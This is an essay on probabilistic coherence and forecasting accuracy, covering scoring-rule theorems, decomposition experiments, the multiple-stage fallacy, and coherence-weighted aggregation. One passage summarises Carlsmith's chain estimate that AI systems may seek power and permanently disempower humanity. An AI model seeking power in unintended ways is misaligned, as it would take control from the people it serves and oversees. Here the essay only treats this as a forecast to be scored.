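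The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes a case, due to Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson, in which every guaranteed improvement in accuracy changes a probability that was already right. Someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and believes heads to degree 0.7 but tails to degree 0.6. The obvious correction, lowering tails to 0.3, isn't a guaranteed improvement, because it would raise her total squared error from 0.65 to 0.98 if the coin landed tails. Any pair that is more accurate than hers however the coin lands must change the 0.7. The nearest coherent pair, 0.55 and 0.45, reduces her error by 0.045 in both cases. The obvious correction reduces it by twice as much on average, given the coin's true chances, so she should clearly prefer it, even though it isn't the kind of improvement the theorem guarantees.

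The right correction can also depend on the scoring rule. If someone gives 0.89 to an event and 0.01 to its negation, the nearest coherent pair is 0.94 and 0.06 under squared error, but about 0.966 and 0.034 under the logarithmic score. If the event doesn't happen, the logarithmic correction has a larger total squared error (1.87) than the original forecasts (1.77). Some philosophers therefore argue that a person with no reason to prefer one scoring rule may reasonably keep her incoherent beliefs. This matters less in a forecasting contest, where the organizers choose the rule in advance.

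The theorem also assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. The encyclopedia gives the example of a mind reader who makes an event happen if a person's probabilities for it and its negation are exactly 0.8 and 0.1, and otherwise makes her forecast inaccurate. The person is most accurate if she keeps those incoherent probabilities. A milder version of this problem could arise if a prominent forecaster predicts a bank's failure and depositors respond by withdrawing their money.

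### Coherent forecasts can be badly wrong

Predd and colleagues also prove the converse, that no rival set of forecasts can beat a coherent one in every outcome. This is because, under a proper score, a coherent forecaster expects her own probabilities to get the lowest penalty. A rival set that did better in every outcome would have a lower expected penalty, which is impossible.

A coherence check therefore can't show which of two coherent forecasters is more accurate. Suppose the office-work forecaster lowers her milestone forecast to 0.336, while a colleague gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for the steps and 0.03 for the milestone. Both sets are coherent, although she thinks the milestone is eleven times as likely as he does. If A fails, her total squared error is 0.60 and his is 0.04. If all three steps happen, hers is 0.73 and his is 2.32. These differences are far larger than the reduction in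 error she could get by moving to the revised set above, which is at most 0.024.

An incoherent forecaster can also beat a coherent one. If all three steps happen, her original, contradictory numbers have a total error of 0.54, lower than that of either coherent set. The theorem guarantees only that some coherent set would have done better than hers, and many others would have done worse. A forecaster who is certain of all three steps and of the milestone is also coherent, but his total error is 2 if A fails.

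Dawid proves in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent forecaster will expect to be well calibrated in the long run, and considers what he calls the result's "destructive implications" for the theory of coherence. That expectation comes from her own probabilities, so it doesn't guarantee that she will be well calibrated. If one forecaster is convinced that it rains on 30% of days and another that it rains on 70%, each will confidently expect to be well calibrated, but at least one will be wrong.

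The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld drew a similar conclusion in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985). He argued that every coherent forecaster is almost sure of her own long-run calibration, so that confidence gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another. He also warned that scoring people on calibration over a short run encourages them to hedge. Suppose a forecaster can tell which days have a 90% chance of rain and which have a 10% chance, and the two kinds of day are equally common. She could say 50% every day and look well calibrated while hiding most of what she knows. Squared error discourages this, because her expected penalty per day is 0.09 if she is honest and 0.25 if she hedges.

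De Finetti didn't think coherence was enough either. Dawid points out in *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity* that de Finetti rejected the idea of objective probabilities but accepted that one forecaster could be better than another. He wanted to compare forecasters by scoring their forecasts against what happened.

### A failed check is more informative than a passed one

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) argues for testing AI systems whose individual answers nobody can verify. A tester who finds a single contradiction knows that at least one answer is wrong, even without knowing the truth. Proving that a system never contradicts itself is usually very hard.

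A probability is wrong here if it differs from what the evidence supports. A failed check gives a minimum size for the error. The office-work forecaster can't reconcile her four original numbers without moving at least one of them by about 0.063, so at least one must be wrong by that much or more. It could be any of the four, and all of them could be wrong by much more. If she had passed the check, the minimum error would have been zero, and the check still wouldn't have set a maximum.

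The square from earlier shows how much error a coherence check can miss. Suppose the evidence supports 0.9 for an event and 0.1 for its negation, but a forecaster gives 0.6 for each. The squared distance between the forecast and the supported probabilities is 0.34. Moving the forecast to the nearest point on the diagonal, (0.5, 0.5), removes 0.02 of this. The remaining 0.32 lies along the diagonal, where every point is coherent, so no coherence check can detect it.

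### When agreement is automatic

A passed check is evidence of good judgment only if a forecaster with poor judgment would have been less likely to pass. Suppose careful forecasters pass some check 80% of the time and careless ones 20%. If we start by thinking that a forecaster is equally likely to be either, a pass should make us 80% confident that she is careful. But if every forecaster calculates the overall probability by multiplying the probabilities of the steps, they all pass, and we should stay at 50%.

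The same problem arises when a forecaster adjusts her numbers until they fit. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replaced their much higher intuitive forecast with the product of the probabilities of their ten steps, so their overall forecast agrees with its components by construction. The evidence of how well their judgments fitted together is the original disagreement, which we know about only because they reported it.

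Adjusting the components to fit the overall forecast is just as easy. A forecaster who has already settled on 0.3 can choose 0.6 and 0.7 for the first two steps, then set the last to about 0.71 so that the product is 0.3. With several steps to adjust, she can reach almost any overall probability without choosing a number that looks odd.

An informative test therefore has to collect the direct forecast separately from the components. This is easier with AI systems than with people. Andrews and Sarkar put each question to a language model in a new session, where it had no access to the other questions or its answers. With people, a researcher can ask the questions weeks apart and record every answer before showing anyone the implied forecast. Asking different people about the whole and the parts also prevents copying, but then a gap between the direct and implied forecasts may only mean that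 the two groups disagree.

Asking related questions in separate sessions helps little if the forecaster recognizes the connection and remembers her earlier answer. Almost anyone asked about an event and then its negation will see that the answers should add up to 1. A forecaster is less likely to notice that her estimates for three steps, scattered among twenty other questions, determine what her answer about office work should be. Passing the office-work check is therefore better evidence that she has a stable view of the subject than passing the negation check.

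The components also need to restrict the overall probability to a narrow range. Hess and Levine distinguish conditions that fix a probability from those that only limit it. The probabilities of a warm rainy day and a cold rainy day must add up to the probability of rain, so they determine it exactly. If three steps have unconditional probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, the probability of all three can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6. Someone who picked a direct forecast at random between 0 and 1 would pass that check half the time. With ten unconditional steps at 0.9 each, they would pass 90% of the time. If each of the original three probabilities is instead conditional on the steps before it, and the checker allows a difference of 0.05 either way, they would pass only 10% of the time.

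Andrews and Sarkar's results show that closely linked questions are useful for exposing incoherence. When they added questions about two stocks jointly to questions about each stock alone, the average arbitrage profit rose by about 0.0024. Asking more questions could explain part of that rise, but they also found less coherence where the logical links were richer in a separate comparison that held the number of questions fixed.

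If the links between questions are disguised, the forecaster may interpret the same phrase differently in each one. If she takes "most office work" to mean most tasks in one question and most jobs in another, her answers can differ without contradicting each other. The checker can vary the order and setting of the questions, but has to define the events exactly the same way each time.

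## Does splitting a forecast into parts improve it or bias it?

When people's direct and implied forecasts disagree, they often trust the implied one because they assume small questions are easier to judge than large ones. *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments* calls this the implicit assumption behind all decision aids. Experiments support this assumption for some estimates of quantities but much less for probabilities, and researchers have hardly tested it on long chains of steps.

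In theory, splitting a forecast can improve it because the parts may be easier to estimate than the whole. A company may have no idea how many units of a new product it will sell, but it may know the size of the market and have a fair guess at its own share. Independent errors in the parts also partly cancel. Suppose the office-work forecaster's 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 each have an independent random error of about 0.1. The error in their product, 0.336, is then about 0.085, slightly less than the error in a single step. But that is about 25% of the product, while the error in each step is only 13% to 17% of its value.

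Splitting a forecast helps more when the parts are combined using total probability, because this averages them. If an oil embargo is known to have a 50% chance, and the two conditional forecasts of an energy crisis each have an independent error of 0.1, the overall forecast has an error of about 0.07. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives an expression for this kind of random error and compares it with the error of a direct judgment.

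### Experiments with quantities

For *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) recruited 280 people through a student newspaper and randomly assigned them to estimate quantities either directly or in parts to be multiplied together. They measured accuracy with an error ratio, where 2 means the estimate was either twice or half the correct answer.

| Quantity | Correct answer | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, in parts |
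|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US (square miles) | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of TV Guide | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
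| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting helped with five of the six large quantities, and three of those improvements were statistically significant. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain as roughly twentyfold, but that figure is the median difference between the two error ratios. Dividing one ratio by the other shows an improvement by a factor of about 4.7 on average, which is still large. On the four small quantities, splitting roughly doubled the average error.

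They had predicted this pattern. Few people have any feel for numbers in the millions, and splitting can let them work with numbers they understand. It didn't on the immigration question, where people were as uncertain about each part as they were about the total, so multiplying the parts multiplied the uncertainty. MacGregor and Armstrong found the same contrast when they reanalysed an earlier experiment. For six large and uncertain quantities, direct estimates were wrong by a factor of 99 and split estimates by a factor of 3. For five smaller, more familiar quantities, direct estimates were wrong by a factor of 1.8 and split estimates by a factor of 2.3.

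Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) found no gain even for quantities. In *Divide and conquer?*, they had people estimate almanac quantities and give ranges of uncertainty. Some people estimated each quantity directly, others estimated components that the researchers had chosen, and a third group chose their own components. Neither kind of splitting had a significant effect on accuracy or calibration, but both reversed the direction of the errors. People who answered directly tended to guess too low, and the true value often fell above their 99th percentile. People who split the question tended to guess too high, and the true value often fell below their 1st percentile.

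### Experiments with probabilities

Estimates of quantities have more room for improvement than probabilities do, because they can be off by a factor of 99, while a probability can't be above 1 and most people already have some feel for a 30% chance. The results for quantities are therefore weak evidence about forecasts built from steps.

Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, tested real forecasts by 36 people. They calculated the probability of compound events from each person's component judgments and compared it with the person's direct forecast. The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated than the direct ones, or better at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't.

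*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) reports a more favourable result. In two experiments, graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions directly and also indirectly, by judging the answer's probability if a related event occurred and if it did not. The probabilities calculated from the indirect judgments were more accurate on a quadratic score than the direct ones, and they changed less when the students answered the questionnaire again. This was probably because combining the judgments reduced random error and made the answers less extreme.

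Both benefits come from averaging, so they may not extend to chains, where the probabilities of the steps are multiplied. If a student is far too confident in one of the two conditional judgments, the law of total probability averages it with the other, which moves the forecast back toward the other judgment. In a chain, the product can be no higher than its lowest factor, and every further step lowers it.

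Tests with language models have also produced mixed results. The pseudonymous writer niplav (2024) had GPT-4 forecast 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that resolved after its training. When the model had to list the necessary conditions and multiply their conditional probabilities, its average logarithmic score was −0.206, against −0.439 for direct forecasts (closer to zero is better). niplav had been 75% confident of the opposite result. But the prompt for direct forecasts allowed only a number as the answer, so the gain may have come from letting the model reason at all. niplav suggests that a plain instruction to think step by step might do even better.

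*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested many prompts on several models. One prompt, written by a superforecaster (someone who ranked among the most accurate forecasters in earlier tournaments), had the models reason with conditional odds ratios. It worsened their Brier scores, which were typically about 0.217, by 0.023. It was the only prompt with a significant effect after correction for the number of comparisons. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently.

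Following the laws of probability may not reliably help because they guarantee the right answer only if the inputs are right. Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011) argue that when people's inputs are noisy, for example because they have seen only a few cases, adding up the considerations is often as accurate as combining them by those laws.

### How shared errors build up

The canceling described above requires independent errors, and the errors in one person's forecast are rarely independent. Someone who is generally pessimistic about a technology is likely to be too pessimistic about every step toward it. If each of her conditional probabilities is 10% too low relative to its correct value, their product is 27% too low after three steps (0.9³ ≈ 0.73) and 65% too low after ten (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

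Independent errors add up much more slowly, with the square root of the number of steps. If each step is wrong by about 10% in a random direction, the typical error in the forecast is about 17% for three steps and 32% for ten. So splitting a forecast into more steps does fairly little harm if the errors are independent, but a lot if they aren't.

Optimistic errors compound when components are multiplied, and a coherence check can't detect them. MacGregor and Armstrong note that if two components are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors and recommends splitting mainly for highly uncertain quantities.

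### More detail can raise a probability or lower it

The wording of the parts also matters. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler propose that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In their theory, each description has a degree of support, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. Its judged probability is its support divided by the total support for it and its alternative. Listing the ways a description could come true, which they call "unpacking" it, tends to increase its support.

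Suppose that, for one forecaster, the claim that AI will do most office work by 2045 has a support of 4 and the claim that it won't has a support of 6. She gives the milestone a probability of 4/10, or 0.4. If a questioner lists several ways AI could get there and support for the first claim rises to 5.5, her probability rises to 5.5/11.5, or 0.48. If he instead lists several things that could prevent it and support for the second claim rises to 9, her probability falls to 4/13, or 0.31. She has learned nothing new in either case, unless one of the items had never occurred to her.

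Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed that unpacking a hypothesis raises its judged probability and unpacking the alternative lowers it. They also found that people's probabilities for an event and its negation add up to about 1, while their probabilities for several separate parts tend to add up to more than the probability of the whole. This pattern isn't universal, since Idson, Krantz and colleagues found errors in both directions in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. Even experts on probability can give numbers that don't add up correctly. In the paper by Lindley and colleagues, one coauthor judged how another would die, and gave 0.33 to heart failure, 0.27 to cancer, 0.23 to other diseases and 0.12 to unnatural causes. These add up to 0.95, but should add up to 1 because they cover every possible cause.

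Support theory suggests that a tree and a chain could bias the same forecaster in opposite directions. A tree unpacks success by listing routes to the outcome, while a chain unpacks failure by listing required steps, each of which could go wrong.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the second bias the multiple-stage fallacy. According to the Arbital wiki entry *Multiple stage fallacy*, listing enough stages on the way to an outcome can make almost anything look improbable, including things that then happen.

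Arbital's main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 he gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, reasoning that Trump had to pass six stages with at best a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%. According to Arbital, 2% may have been a reasonable forecast in 2015, since unlikely things do happen, and the mistake was more likely in the conditional estimates. If Trump had already passed four stages, he was probably a much stronger candidate than Silver had assumed, and so had better than even odds in the fifth.

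Suppose a candidate must pass six stages to win a nomination. He has a 5% chance of being strong, in which case he passes each stage with probability 0.9, and a 95% chance of being weak, in which case he passes each with probability 0.4. His chance of passing the first stage is 0.425. Using that figure for all six stages gives a 0.6% chance of the nomination, but the correct answer is 3.0%, about five times as high, because each success makes it more likely that he is strong. After four successes he is more likely to be strong than weak, and his chance of passing the last two is 53%, compared with 18% if 0.425 is used for both.

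Forecasters can make this mistake even if they know the chain rule, as Silver certainly did. The entry argues that people find it hard to change their minds as much when they imagine a surprising success as they would if they saw it. People also avoid extreme probabilities. If ten steps each have a 97% chance, the product is 74%, but a forecaster who refuses to go above 90% for any step can't get more than 35%.

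The other source of error is leaving a route off the list. The essayist Gwern compares this mistake to failing a creativity test in which people have to make a candle holder from a few household objects and don't see that a box can be used as something other than a container. Omitted routes matter most when the product is small. Adding an independent route with a 5% chance raises a forecast of 33.6% to about 37%, but raises one of 0.4% to more than 5%.

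The chain rule is a theorem, and some long chains really are improbable, so Yudkowsky goes too far in concluding that nobody should use the method. The chance of six heads in a row, for example, is 1.6%. Calling a forecast a multiple-stage fallacy isn't enough to reject it, because the same label could be applied to any chain, including the correct ones. A critic needs to show which conditional probability is too low or which route is missing. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman defends on these grounds his estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. He considered alternatives to his main route, such as physically reviving the body instead of scanning the brain, and thought they were too unlikely to matter.

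Avoiding extreme probabilities doesn't always lower the product, either. If three steps each have a 20% chance and a cautious forecaster gives each one 35%, her product is 4.3% when it should be 0.8%. The fallacy is a risk mainly in chains whose steps are individually likely, or whose early successes would make the later ones much more likely.

### Ten steps to transformative AI

The ten-step forecast for 2043 by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders is the standard test case because they tried in advance to answer the objection that splitting a forecast can bias it.

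| Step, conditional on those before it | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents suitable algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
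| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

They answer the objection about omitted routes by saying that they kept the steps generic, without rigid assumptions about algorithms, requirements or timing. Their one firm assumption is that AI in 2043 will run on semiconductor chips from expensive factories. They add that their conditional probabilities allow for much cheaper chips and a greater threat from regulation in a world approaching such AI.

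Critics have questioned several of these figures. One objection is that the 38% chance of the last five steps all going well is too low. If the first five steps have only a 1% chance of happening by 2043, then when they do happen in time, they probably happen just before 2043, which leaves little time for anything to go wrong afterward. The authors reply that the last five steps cover disasters that come earlier and stop an otherwise successful effort. That answers the objection about timing, but it makes the conditions harder to keep track of. Much of the 30% risk from war comes from a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Taiwan would probably matter less in a world that is building chip factories on a massive scale, and the authors accepted that they might have relied too heavily on where chips are made today.

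Critics also disputed the second step, pointing out that an AI need not take as long as a person to learn a job, because thousands of copies can practise in parallel. Sanders answered that collecting real-world data is the slow part, because developers have to deploy a system, gather data, train the system and deploy it again. Calling the chain a fallacy wouldn't settle this disagreement about AI.

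The most damaging objection is about missing routes. The chain includes five kinds of shock that could slow AI down but none that could speed it up, such as an international race or an investment boom. One critic added three of these, each with a 5% chance of putting the world on track by itself, and the forecast rose from 0.4% to about 14%. With a 1% chance each, it would be about 3%. The authors replied that they hadn't given such events a separate probability, and that doing so was reasonable and would lead to much higher numbers. Defenders of the forecast can still argue that if the first five steps are as unlikely as the authors estimate, most worlds will miss the target by decades, and a boom won't make up the delay. But adding three small possibilities can raise the forecast by a factor of 35, so it doesn't support a confident "less than 1%".

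A good result on one step can also make up for a bad result on another. If five independent quantities vary symmetrically around their averages, their total has a 1 in 2 chance of being above average, although the chance that all five are above average is only 1 in 32. Similarly, very efficient software could compensate for disappointing hardware. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for this within the cost step. They expect hardware in 2043 to be about a thousand times less efficient than the brain, and give an 80% chance that AI will need between a ten-thousandth and ten thousand times as much computation as the brain does. A bell curve with that spread gives software about a 17% chance of making up the factor of a thousand, which is close to their 16%.

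The first step, inventing suitable algorithms by 2043, looks considerably more likely in late 2026 than it did when the essay appeared in June 2023. AI systems already do a lot of skilled computer work with little supervision, so 60% now seems low. The second step is less clear, because the essay's target includes physical jobs that AI has to learn in the real world. But even if both steps were certain and nothing else changed, the product would rise only to 1.7%.

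Other estimates would probably change too. Fast progress in software is also evidence about how much computation AI will need. If the expected need were ten times smaller, the same bell curve would put the cost step at 26% instead of 17%, and it would be easier to build enough chips. Updating the first two rows but not the other eight would be a mistake, just like giving Trump even odds in the fifth stage after he had won four.

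*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, uses a shorter chain. He estimated the chance that by 2070 it will be feasible to build AI that can plan and act on its own at a high level (65%), that there will be strong incentives to build it (80%), and that it will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but are still attractive to use (40%). If all that holds, he estimated the chance that some systems will seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%), that this will permanently disempower humanity (40%), and that the result will be an existential catastrophe (95%). The product is about 5%.

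In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. This need not reflect a major change of mind, because raising each of the first five probabilities by 15% doubles the product, and none of them moves by more than 12 percentage points. Few people could confidently say whether such a step deserves 40% or 46%. Shared errors could also make the overall estimate too high. If AI turns out to be less powerful than Carlsmith assumed, it will be less attractive to build, less able to do damage and less able to overpower humanity, so several of his estimates would be too high at once.

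### Which figure to trust

Lindley and colleagues suggest treating the direct and implied forecasts as two imperfect measurements of the same belief. They compare this to surveying, where the measured angles and distances are never quite consistent, so the surveyor looks for the positions that best fit all of them, giving more weight to the more precise measurements.

In one example, a person puts his chance of dying from cancer at 0.35. He also gives himself a 0.40 chance of getting cancer and a 0.70 chance of dying from it if he does, which implies a 0.28 chance of dying from cancer. If all three judgments are equally precise and their errors are independent, the implied forecast is somewhat more precise than the direct one, so it gets about 61% of the weight when the two are combined, and the reconciled forecast is 0.31.

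The same method gives the office-work forecaster a reconciled forecast of about 0.4, between her direct forecast of 0.5 and her implied forecast of 0.336. If the errors in her three steps have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the implied forecast becomes less precise than the direct one, and the reconciled forecast rises to about 0.43. Lindley and colleagues find that correlations generally change the reconciled forecast only slightly but have a large effect on how much confidence it deserves. In their energy-crisis example, the reconciled forecast is 0.67 whether the errors are independent or all have a correlation of 0.5, but it is three times as precise as the direct forecast in the first case and only 1.5 times as precise in the second.

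The weights are hard to determine. Lindley and colleagues ask the forecaster to set upper and lower limits for each judgment, and concede that judging the correlations may be too hard for anyone. Their simplest method estimates only what the forecaster would believe if she were coherent. An outsider who wants to know what will happen must also consider how good her beliefs are, since a bias that affects both forecasts will affect any average of them.

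The experiments give some guidance on how to weight the two figures. The figure implied by the components deserves more weight when the whole is a large, unfamiliar quantity and the forecaster knows the parts well, or when the calculation averages the components. The direct forecast deserves more weight when the calculation multiplies a long chain of guesses that are no better informed than a guess about the whole. A good record on similar overall questions also gives a forecaster reason to trust her direct forecast, regardless of the chain.

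Averaging works poorly when the two figures are far apart. A forecaster might accept the 0.4% from the ten-step chain but have a direct forecast of 20%. Averaging the probabilities gives about 10%, while averaging the log-odds, the scale that Lindley and colleagues prefer for small probabilities, gives about 3%. The choice of scale then matters more than most of the evidence. The forecaster would do better to find which step or missing route accounts for the gap, and change whichever figure they can no longer defend.

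## Are people with more coherent judgments better forecasters?

On the whole, people with more coherent judgments are better forecasters, but the difference in accuracy between individuals is usually small, and the earliest studies did not detect it. Coherence has been more useful for combining the judgments of a group, because people whose answers about a topic are consistent with each other are more likely to know something about it.

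The psychologists George Wright and Peter Ayton found no consistent link between coherence and forecasting performance in 1987, and Wright looked for one again in two later studies. There was good reason to expect a link, because a forecaster whose probabilities for an event and its negation always add up to 1.2 can't be well calibrated on both. In the 1988 study, 36 people forecast real events, such as whether the pound would fall below one dollar within two months. Wright and colleagues found no significant correlation between the coherence of a person's forecasts and their calibration. Most people were better calibrated when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds, and they were generally more coherent too.

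In a 1994 study of probability judgments about snooker by Wright, Rowe, Bolger and Gammack, self-rated experts were more coherent than self-rated novices about the chance that at least one of two events would happen. But Wright and colleagues report in their 2009 review that a person's incoherence was again unrelated to their miscalibration. They also found only mixed evidence that knowing a subject makes people coherent about it. In one study, people who thought they knew more than their peers about soccer and statistics were slightly more coherent, but in another, professional restaurant managers gave incoherent probabilities for the causes of a restaurant's failure.

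In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2024) argue that Wright's studies were too small to rule out a link. A study of 36 people has only about a one in five chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2, and raising that chance to four in five would take nearly 200 people. The studies also squared each error when scoring accuracy, so errors in both directions counted, but they scored coherence with a plain average, in which opposite errors canceled. A person whose probabilities for an event and its negation added up to 1.2 on half the questions and 0.8 on the rest would have scored as perfectly coherent.

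Collins and colleagues point to newer studies that did find correlations, including one on predictions of the 2011 baseball championship. Another, which tested experienced golfers on putting, is weaker evidence than it sounds. According to Mellers and colleagues, it compared accuracy with how consistent and discriminating the golfers were, which has little to do with the laws of probability. Mellers and colleagues also list a 2012 study of college students among those that found a weak connection, while Collins and colleagues cite it as evidence that there is one. These descriptions can both be right, since a correlation can be real but weak.

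### Testing superforecasters

Mellers and colleagues tested the coherence of people already known to be accurate. These superforecasters came from the top 2% of participants in geopolitical forecasting tournaments run for the US intelligence community. The researchers compared them with less accurate forecasters from the same tournaments and with undergraduates who had never forecast. The first of two online surveys had 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters and 92 undergraduates. The second, six months later, had 67, 90 and 186 respectively, and some forecasters took both.

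The first survey tested whether people could recognize useful evidence. In one task, they had to work out which of two teams had sent a coded message, and could look up two of four facts about the teams' past messages. Two facts helped only if they described the same feature for both teams, so someone choosing at random would pick a useful pair a third of the time. Superforecasters did so 41% of the time, regular forecasters 36% and undergraduates 32%. The differences between the groups weren't statistically significant, although only the superforecasters did significantly better than chance. The gaps were wider on two medical puzzles. In one, 77% of superforecasters picked the more informative of two tests, against 63% of regular forecasters and 54% of undergraduates. In the other, 71% of superforecasters, 63% of regular forecasters and 38% of undergraduates declined a test that couldn't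 usefully change the treatment.

The second survey used five problems that require Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect is known. An answer counted as correct if it was within one percentage point of the exact value.

| Problem | Correct answer | Superforecasters correct | Regular forecasters correct | Undergraduates correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an engine part really cracked if a scan flags it? | 47% | 46% | 19% | 6% |
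| Which of two urns did a black ball come from? | 29% | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| Does a woman with a positive mammogram have cancer? | 7.8% | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Which of two jars did a plain cookie come from? | 60% | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| Does a person with a positive HIV test have HIV? | 20% | 78% | 49% | 44% |

On average, superforecasters got about half of these right, regular forecasters a quarter and undergraduates a fifth. But superforecasters who answered incorrectly were generally about as far off as others who did, so the superforecasters' advantage came from more of them knowing or applying the rule, rather than from better intuition about the answer.

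Mellers and colleagues also combined all the measures from each survey into one score. It correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second, far stronger than the weak links found in earlier research. They estimate that with perfectly reliable tests the correlations would have been 0.73 and more than 0.8. Some caution is warranted, partly because the size of this correction implies that the two scores had reliabilities of only about 0.4 and 0.5, where 1 is perfect. Comparing an elite group with everyone else also produces a higher correlation than a sample of ordinary forecasters would. The combined score also includes measures of things other than coherence, such as how narrow a range of probabilities people thought a word like "likely" could cover.

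The comparison has other weaknesses. The regular forecasters had no training in probability and worked alone, while the superforecasters worked in teams that shared information and reviewed their mistakes. Those conditions could explain some of the difference in coherence. The tests were also puzzles with calculable answers. They show that accurate forecasters tend to know the rules of probability, but not that their tournament forecasts were consistent with one another.

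Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, provide stronger evidence that coherence and accuracy are linked across individuals. Their questionnaire, the Coherence Forecasting Scale, tests whether people apply rules such as the one for complements. In three tournaments with incentives for accuracy, people with higher scores forecast more accurately. The scale predicted accuracy better than any other personal or demographic measure the researchers collected. A forecaster's record, where one exists, is still more informative. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021), in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, say that past accuracy consistently predicts future accuracy better than any other factor.

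### Does coherence cause accuracy?

People might be both coherent and accurate because they are intelligent. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy in a geopolitical tournament. In the 2012 study of college students, intelligence correlated on average at 0.17 with accuracy and 0.28 with coherence. If intelligence were the only link between accuracy and coherence, they would correlate at only about 0.17 × 0.28 = 0.05. Measured intelligence therefore seems unable to explain a correlation of 0.2 by itself, though an imperfect test understates the influence of intelligence.

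Effort and education could also contribute to the link between coherence and accuracy. The superforecasters attempted more questions than other forecasters and updated their predictions more often. Forecasters that conscientious may also be more likely to check that their probabilities add up.

An organizer can use coherence to find good forecasters without knowing why it goes with accuracy, but the reason matters to anyone who hopes to improve forecasters by making them coherent. If conscientious people are accurate because they read more about each question, teaching a careless forecaster to make his numbers add up won't give him the knowledge he lacks.

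### Giving coherent people more weight

Coherence weighting gives more influence to people who contradict themselves less, whereas a simple average counts everyone's forecast equally. It requires each person to answer at least two logically related questions, but it doesn't require a record of past forecasts. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) uses a version of this method.

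Each person assigns probabilities to four hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. The researcher first moves each person's numbers to the nearest coherent set, which is called coherentization. If someone says 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the total is 1.2, so the researcher lowers each number by 0.05. The researcher then calculates the distance d that the numbers moved, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In this example, d = √(4 × 0.05²) = 0.1. Each person gets a weight of e^(−5d), which is 1 for perfect coherence and falls toward zero as d grows. Finally, the researcher takes the weighted average of the corrected probabilities.

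| Stated probabilities | Corrected probabilities | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.61 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.08 |

For these three people, the weighted average is 0.13, 0.22, 0.37 and 0.28. With equal weights, it would be 0.17, 0.23, 0.33 and 0.27. The weighting almost eliminates the influence of the last person, who probably said 0.5 each time to mean "I don't know".

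The 5 in the formula sets how severely the method penalizes incoherence, and other formulas are possible. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (Fan, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) tested several kinds of weighting, both on probabilities that people stated directly and on probabilities calculated from relative judgments. One of its formulas uses only a person's coherence rank, so the second most coherent person gets half the weight of the first, even if the two are almost equally coherent.

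### Where the improvement comes from

A weighted average can beat the original forecasts even if coherent people know no more than others. Averaging cancels some of the errors that different people make, and coherentization lowers the total squared error whatever the outcome, as Predd and colleagues proved. Only improvement beyond these two effects suggests that coherent people know more.

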